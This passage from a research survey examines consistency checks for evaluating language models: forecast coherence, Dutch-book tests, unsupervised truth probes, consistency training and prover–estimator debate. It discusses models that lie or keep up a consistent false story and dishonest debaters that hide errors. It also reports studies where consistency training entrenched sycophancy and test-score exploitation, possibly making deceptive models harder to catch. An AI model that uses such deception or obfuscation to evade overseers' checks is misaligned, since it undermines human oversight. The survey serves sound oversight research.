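*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten rules for forecasts. Two paraphrases must get the same probability, and the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%. A rule for conditional probabilities requires the chance of $P$, multiplied by the chance of $Q$ if $P$ happens, to equal the chance of both.

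To compare violations of different rules, they calculate the arbitrage profit, the amount a trader could win from the forecaster whatever happens. The trader may replace any stated probability $f$ with a new one, $p$. The trader then earns $\ln(p/f)$ dollars if the claim is true and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$ dollars if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss.

Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. The trader changes these to 45% and 55%. If the candidate wins, the trader loses about 11 cents on the first change and gains about 12 on the second. If the candidate doesn't win, the trader gains about 10 cents and loses about 9. Either way, the profit is about one cent. In general, if the model gives a claim $f$ and its denial $g$, the guaranteed profit is

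$$-2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{f(1-g)}+\sqrt{(1-f)g}\Bigr).$$

The profit is larger when the inconsistent forecasts are near certainty. Probabilities of 99% for a claim and 11% for its denial also add up to 110%, but the profit is nearly six cents. That seems right, because the second forecast implies an 11% chance that the claim is false, while the first implies only 1%.

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of one cent or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the denial checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites.

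They then tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using eight language models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's arbitrage score and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

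| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Claim and denial | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The overall figures are encouraging, but better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a college-level exam, which has nothing to do with forecasting, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined arbitrage score correlated only slightly more strongly, though a second measure of inconsistency, based on standard deviations, reached 0.85 and 0.66. The simplest checks, on paraphrases and denials, were of little use on the news questions. These correlations compare forecasters with one another, so they might help someone choose a model but don't show which of its answers to trust.

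### Checking every rule at once

A model that passes ten consistency checks can still fail an eleventh. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that an evaluator can avoid this problem by checking whether any combination of bets at the model's stated probabilities guarantees a profit. By de Finetti's theorem, if none does, some probability distribution fits all the model's answers, so no further coherence test on the same answers could find a fault.

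Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to 15 models. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next day. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two return ranges but 81.67% to the range that combined them, which is 3.34 points more than the sum of the parts. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole makes 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does. The profit also sets a minimum for the model's error. Correct probabilities for the parts would add up to the probability of the whole, so at least one of the three must be off by at least 1.1 points.

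The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so a typical set of Mistral's answers had at least one probability that was off by about 20 points. The models' ranking by profit closely matched their ranking by Brier score (rank correlation 0.91). But the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216 while average profit varied about a hundredfold.

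Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user felt optimistic about the stock or that the user's phone battery was at 70%. When one prompt asked about all 14 events together, incoherence almost disappeared. A model that sees all the questions can adjust its answers to make them consistent, so the forecasts weren't necessarily better. Such adjustment may also explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared probabilities for different outcomes of the same event, found that most models did very well on two simple consistency checks.

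Improving calibration also does not always improve coherence. Matta and colleagues found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of reducing calibration error left such violations unchanged.

### Removing contradictions

Contradictions may reveal errors, so Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing them makes a model's forecasts more accurate. They replaced the forecasts with the trader's corrected ones, which weren't reliably more accurate. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably on other rules.

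Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the news, and generated related questions for each original question. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for each group of questions and revise the forecasts together. The table compares this with other methods on 1,587 new questions. The last column covers sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100%.

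| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Closest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The trained model left some contradictions but improved accuracy the most. Most of its advantage came from the reasoning, without which the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but correcting it well requires knowing which forecast has better support. The trained model had also learned from questions with known outcomes, so its success doesn't show that consistency can replace known answers.

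Training on outcomes can also improve consistency as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model trained to forecast had 15% less arbitrage afterwards, although it became less consistent on denials.

### Philosophical questions

Some questions, such as whether insects are conscious, may never get an agreed answer. In a preliminary experiment that a colleague reposted on the forum LessWrong, Caspar Oesterheld asked whether consistency could measure how well a model reasons about such questions. The experiment used a collection of expert-rated arguments. Epoch AI, which publishes results on this collection, says it contains 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, in fields such as philosophy and decision theory.

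Oesterheld made 398 slightly reworded arguments and had models rate each original and its rewording 20 to 40 times. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be a model's average ratings for the two wordings, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ the variances of its ratings, and $n$ the number of ratings of each. The inconsistency for one pair is

$$\frac{(\bar x-\bar y)^2-(s_x^2+s_y^2)/n}{V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the model's ratings across the whole collection. The subtraction removes the difference that random sampling would produce by itself. Dividing by $V$ stops a model from scoring well just by giving every argument nearly the same rating, which is a fault of the robustness scores described earlier.

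Across 32 models, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with errors in ranking the arguments, or 0.19 if one extreme model is included. Oesterheld also tested GPT-5 nano with 116 combinations of prompt and temperature, which is a closer test of whether making a model more consistent would make it better. The correlation was 0.24, so consistency accounted for about 6% of the variation in performance. For Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was only 0.03. Both measurements were noisy, which weakens correlations, so the real relationship could be stronger. At present, someone who picked the most consistent prompt could expect only a small improvement.

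### Consistently wrong or dishonest

All of this evidence concerns averages. An individual answer can pass every consistency check and still be false, as with persistent errors. Kadane's coherent but mistaken rain forecaster is an extreme case, because asking the forecaster about more events would never reveal a contradiction.

Defenders of consistency checks reply that real models aren't so simple. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model would struggle to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the checks might catch lies, on the assumption that true answers are easier to keep consistent. A liar under cross-examination, for example, has to keep track of a whole invented story. However, a capable model might be able to work out the implications of its story as well as those of the facts. A popular misconception is even easier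 to maintain, because the training text may already contain a complete version of it.

Research on models' hidden states tested a strong form of this reply. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed that few things a model represents, other than truth, are consistent across a statement and its denial. Its method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question with both "Yes" and "No" and trains a probe on the model's hidden states without any answer key. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimizes

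$$\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this objective perfectly. For example, a probe could set $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when it has an odd number. Both terms would then be zero for every question, even though the probe's output depends only on the letter count and not on which answer is correct.

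The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes that should have detected whether each review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, each prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, and the probes learned to detect her opinion.

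More consistency rules would exclude the letter-counting probe, but they may not exclude a probe that tracks Alice's beliefs, because a person's beliefs can be consistent and false. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have trouble separating a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it simulates. Even if a probe tracked the right property, researchers would need some outside information to determine which end of its scale means "true".

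### Consistency as a training signal

Pres and colleagues want developers to train models for consistency anyway, because people can often specify how answers should be related when they can't specify the answers. One of their proposals is to maximize

$$\mathcal L+\lambda\,\mathbb E[\phi],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is an ordinary training objective that discourages useless solutions, $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent set of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency matters. They note that training for calibration is different from their earlier examples because it needs an external source of correct answers.

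Training on coherence can work well without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another, each of which a model can predict from the rest. The paper used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that performed about as well as one trained with human supervision.

That seems hard to reconcile with Farquhar and colleagues' proof, since many false sets of labels are also consistent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers the explanation that such methods favour the set of labels most natural to the pretrained model. That set will probably be close to the truth if the model's training text is mostly right about a subject, but if the text repeats a shared mistake, the method will probably reproduce it.

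In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table combines the runs of all seven methods for three of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
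| Sycophancy | 25% |

One of the seven methods trains a model to process a prompt the same way with or without a misleading cue. It cut the exploitation of scoring flaws by 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19. Africa and Mani suggest that exploiting a test takes many unstable forms, whereas agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works almost everywhere. Their sycophantic models also gave sycophantic answers to the prompts without the cue, so training taught them to match bad examples.

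The danger may be smaller for ordinary chat models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed it in the versions trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani didn't test deliberate deception, though they expect it to be coherent too. If they are right, training for consistency could make a deceptive model harder to catch with consistency checks.

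### Prover–estimator debate

The methods so far compare a model's answers only with each other. Debate adds a human judgment at the end. In one version, an AI system splits a difficult claim into simpler ones, an opponent chooses one to attack, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding an error where nobody can find it. Suppose the debater says that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so one of these claims must be false. But finding out which one would require factoring the number, which may be practically impossible.

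Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have the opponent give probabilities instead. Each round works as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability, for the claim under discussion, is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits that claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
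4. The prover earns a reward if these new probabilities imply that the old one was wrong in the direction it named, and pays a penalty if they imply the opposite.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the final round, human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and a 0% chance that all ten are true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says 90% is too low, then once the truth is revealed it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its expected reward is zero. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without finding the false subclaim. It only needs probabilities whose errors the prover can't predict, which is calibration relative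 to what the prover can detect.

The estimator could use the same strategy against a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about each step. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being assessed wrongly.

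If a conclusion requires all ten subclaims, $\rho$ is 10, because ten 5% chances of error could add up to 50%. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and 20 of 30 did. This conclusion fails only if at least five of the 20 are wrong. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, that happens at most 20% of the time, even if the errors tend to occur together, so $\rho$ is 4.

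Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover has an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the debate, if it has a stable argument and can answer the argument's subclaims correctly. They also prove that an estimator can limit any prover's average payoff to about that amount times the prover's accuracy, even if the argument is unstable. An earlier version of the proof contained an error because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability, as in the drug example.

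These theorems are about ideal debaters, and the numbers may be hard to achieve in practice. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/256. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The protocol also treats human judgment in the final round as correct, so it can't expose a mistake that the judges share.

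### Extending calibration to questions without answers

An overseer could instead measure calibration on questions with known answers and assume that it carries over. For every level of confidence $c$, this assumes

$$P(\text{correct}\mid c,\text{uncheckable})=P(\text{correct}\mid c,\text{checkable}).$$

The assumption can hold even if the uncheckable questions are harder, provided the model lowers its confidence to match. It fails if whatever makes a question uncheckable also makes the model's confidence misleading, and there are reasons to expect this. Developers can reward a model for being right about mathematics, but on questions nobody can settle, they may only be able to reward it for convincing people. Calibration can change even between sets of checkable questions, as it did for the AI judge in the previous section.

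Andrews and Sarkar provide a small piece of direct evidence. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet. The guaranteed profit was 0.007 to 0.008 on these questions and 0.002 on next-day returns, so the model's probabilities were three to four times less coherent on the distant questions, even though it received the same history and return ranges. Its calibration on next-day returns would therefore be doubtful evidence of its calibration on distant ones.

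Checking for consistency only partly avoids this problem. A contradiction proves an error even when nobody knows the right answer. But researchers can only measure how consistency relates to accuracy on questions with known answers, so treating consistency as a sign of accuracy on other questions assumes that the same relationship holds there.

Researchers can test both extrapolations on questions whose answers the overseer will only learn later. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can check whether the models that contradicted themselves least in earlier years were also the most accurate. Until then, an overseer can sort checkable questions by difficulty and see whether calibration gets steadily worse as they get harder. If it does, it will probably be worse still on questions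 too hard for anyone to check.
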